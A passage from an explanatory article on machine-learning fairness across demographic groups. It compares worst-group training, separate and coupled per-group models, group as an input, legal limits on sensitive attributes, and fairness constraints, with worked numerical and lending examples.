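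A developer would have to identify a good source beforehand. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing one that brings the model's rate of positive predictions for the group closer to the group's true base rate. This requires recorded outcomes for that group at the hospital that will use the model.

### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Another remedy keeps the data but changes the objective. Instead of minimizing the average loss, worst-group training chooses the classifier f that achieves

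minimum over f of [maximum over groups g of loss_g(f)]

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) derives this objective from the goal of performing well under any mixture of the groups. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so performing well under every mixture means minimizing that group's loss.

If the groups share a predictive rule that the model can express, this objective can help a small group that ordinary training neglects, but it doesn't supply missing examples. According to the 2019 paper, a low training loss in the worst group may not carry over to new cases, and a flexible model can memorize a small group. Similarly, if one group has much noisier labels, training either overfits to the noise or fails to equalize the losses, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

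When the groups' predictive rules conflict, worst-group training raises one group's accuracy by lowering the other's. In the earlier example with one binary feature, the pooled classifier is right for 90% of A and 30% of B. Following B's rule instead gives 10% for A and 70% for B. Choosing between the two rules by a fair coin toss gives 50% for both groups, and no classifier that ignores group can do better for the worse-served one. Predicting "positive" for everybody does equally well. Compared with the pooled classifier, A loses 40 points and B gains 20. Using a separate rule for each group would give 90% for A and 70% for B.

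The loss is less severe when some features work the same way in both groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyzes two features, one of which predicts opposite outcomes in the two groups. The linear classifier with the lowest worst-group error gives that feature zero weight. Suppose a positive outcome shifts the conflicting feature by 2 standard deviations from its midpoint, up in one group and down in the other, and shifts the shared feature up by 1 in both. A negative outcome shifts each feature the opposite way. Worst-group training then gives 84% accuracy in both groups, while separate classifiers reach nearly 99%. If the pooled classifier instead used the first group's rule, it would be right for nearly 99% of that group and only 9% of the other.

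### Separate models and group as an input

A model that knows each person's group can avoid this trade-off. One option is to train a separate classifier for each group. This handles any conflict between the groups' predictive rules, but it may be less accurate for a small group because that group's classifier can't learn from the other groups' data.

Another option is to add group as an input to a single model, but this resolves a conflict only if the model can use the other features differently in each group. An ordinary logistic regression can raise or lower everyone's odds in a group, but it must give the other features the same weights in both. In the binary-feature example with equal groups, it still predicts 60% at X=1 and 40% at X=0 for everyone, so the accuracies remain 90% and 30%. It also needs an interaction, a term that lets the weight on X differ between groups. Decision trees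 and neural networks can learn interactions without having them specified, if they have enough examples.

### Coupled networks

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues propose a compromise. Each group gets its own network, but a penalty pulls the networks' weights towards each other. For two groups, training minimizes

[loss of A's network on A's data] + [loss of B's network on B's data] + (λ/2) · (|W_A|² + |W_B|²) + (γ/2) · |W_A − W_B|²

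where W_A and W_B are the weights. The term with λ discourages large weights, and γ sets the strength of the coupling. With γ at zero, the networks are separate. With a very large γ, linear networks share all their weights but keep separate intercepts, as in a logistic regression with group as an input. Developers can choose γ by testing different values on held-out data.

The earlier regression illustrates why a compromise can work better than either extreme. Suppose the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions is 50% of the noise variance. Suppose also that B uses the best weighted average of the two separately fitted models, which is a simplified form of coupling. The table gives B's extra squared error as a percentage of the noise variance.

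| Model used for B | 950 examples from A, 50 from B | 9,500 examples from A, 500 from B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 69% | 4.2% |
| Pooled | 47% | 45% |
| Weighted average | 30% | 3.9% |

With 50 examples, the best average gives B's own model 43% of the weight. With 500 examples, that weight rises to 92%, and averaging is little better than separate training. Coupling is therefore most useful when a group has too few examples and its rule differs somewhat from the larger group's.

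Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared coupling with reweighting in their teacher-mixture model, using several fairness measures, including equal selection rates and equal true positive rates. With reweighting, each measure was usually best at a different group weight. In the one setting where the best weights were nearly the same, accuracy fell sharply for both groups. With coupled networks, nearly the same coupling strength was best for all the measures and for the accuracy gap, and the larger group's accuracy did not fall. Preliminary tests on CelebA gave similar results. The method still needs testing on more complex networks and data.

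### Legal limits on using group membership

Separate models, coupled networks and models with group as an input need a person's group label when they make a prediction. Reweighting and worst-group training need group labels only during training. An organization may not have these labels because it never asked or people declined to answer.

The law may also forbid using a sensitive attribute. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prevents lenders from basing decisions explicitly on race or gender, as Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) note in *Fairness May Backfire*. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. Yang and colleagues add that the law can permit models to use sensitive attributes in medicine, where diseases may develop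 differently across groups.

A lender could therefore find that two groups have conflicting rules and still be unable to use separate classifiers.

### Fairness constraints on models that ignore group

Developers who cannot use group membership in predictions can still train a model under a limit on the gap between groups. Yang and colleagues prove that such a limit can lower the selection rate of both groups. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and the best possible classifier, so the result does not depend on poor training.

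If a model may use group membership, the best way to meet the constraint is to raise the cut-off for the group with the higher rate and lower it for the other. The disadvantaged group's rate then never falls. A model that ignores group can't do this. For a limit on the gap in selection rates, it selects people with features x if

P(Y=1 | x) > c + λ · [P(A | x) / P(A) − P(B | x) / P(B)]

where c is the usual cut-off, λ is large enough to meet the limit, and A is the group with the higher selection rate. This raises the cut-off for features that are relatively common in A and lowers it for features that are relatively common in B. Some members of B have features typical of A. Yang and colleagues call people whose features resemble the other group's "masked" candidates.

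Suppose a lender has equally many applicants from each group and approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying:

| Credit history | Fraction of A | Fraction of B | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Fair | 50% | 20% | 55% |
| Weak | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Without a constraint, the lender approves 70% of A and 40% of B. To equalize the rates without using group membership, it could reject everyone with a fair history or approve everyone with a weak one. Rejecting applicants with fair histories causes far fewer errors, because they are only slightly more likely to repay than to default. Approval then falls to 20% in both groups, and the masked applicants from B with fair histories no longer get loans. A lender that could use group membership would reject only some of A's applicants with fair histories and approve 40% of each group.

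The constraint can also raise both rates. If applicants with fair histories repaid 90% of the time and those with weak histories 45%, approving everybody would be the cheapest way to equalize the rates. This isn't necessarily good for the applicants, because more than half of those with weak histories would default.

The groups in this example have the same predictive rule, and no data are missing. A fairness constraint can therefore make both groups worse off even when neither source of the gap is present. Whether it does depends on which features have probabilities near the cut-off and which group typically has those features.

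### Measuring new variables

New features can remove a conflict without giving the model each person's group. They remove it completely if group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the old and new features provide. In the earlier example, an unmeasured advantage raises the chance of success from 20% to 80% and is much more common in A, so the overall chance is 74% in A and 26% in B. Measuring the advantage gives both groups the same rule and an accuracy of 80%. Adding group membership instead would give an accuracy of only 74%, because the model would make the same prediction for everyone in a group.

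An imperfect measurement can still help. Suppose a questionnaire identifies the advantage correctly 90% of the time in both groups. People whose answers indicate the advantage then have a 79% chance of success in group A and a 50% chance in group B. Everyone else has a 50% chance in A and a 21% chance in B. The rules still differ, but the groups no longer need opposite predictions.

Adding features doesn't make up for a shortage of examples and can increase the error the shortage causes. In a separate regression on B's 50 examples, adding a twenty-first feature with no predictive value would raise the extra error from 69% to 75% of the noise variance. The same addition would hardly affect a pooled model with 1,000 examples.

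The new variable may also be available only for some people. Doctors order different tests for different patients, so a laboratory result added to a model will often be missing. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) treats each combination of available tests as a group and minimizes the worst group's loss, because the combinations that doctors order may change over time. This keeps training from neglecting patients with rare combinations, but it cannot recover the information a missing test would have provided.
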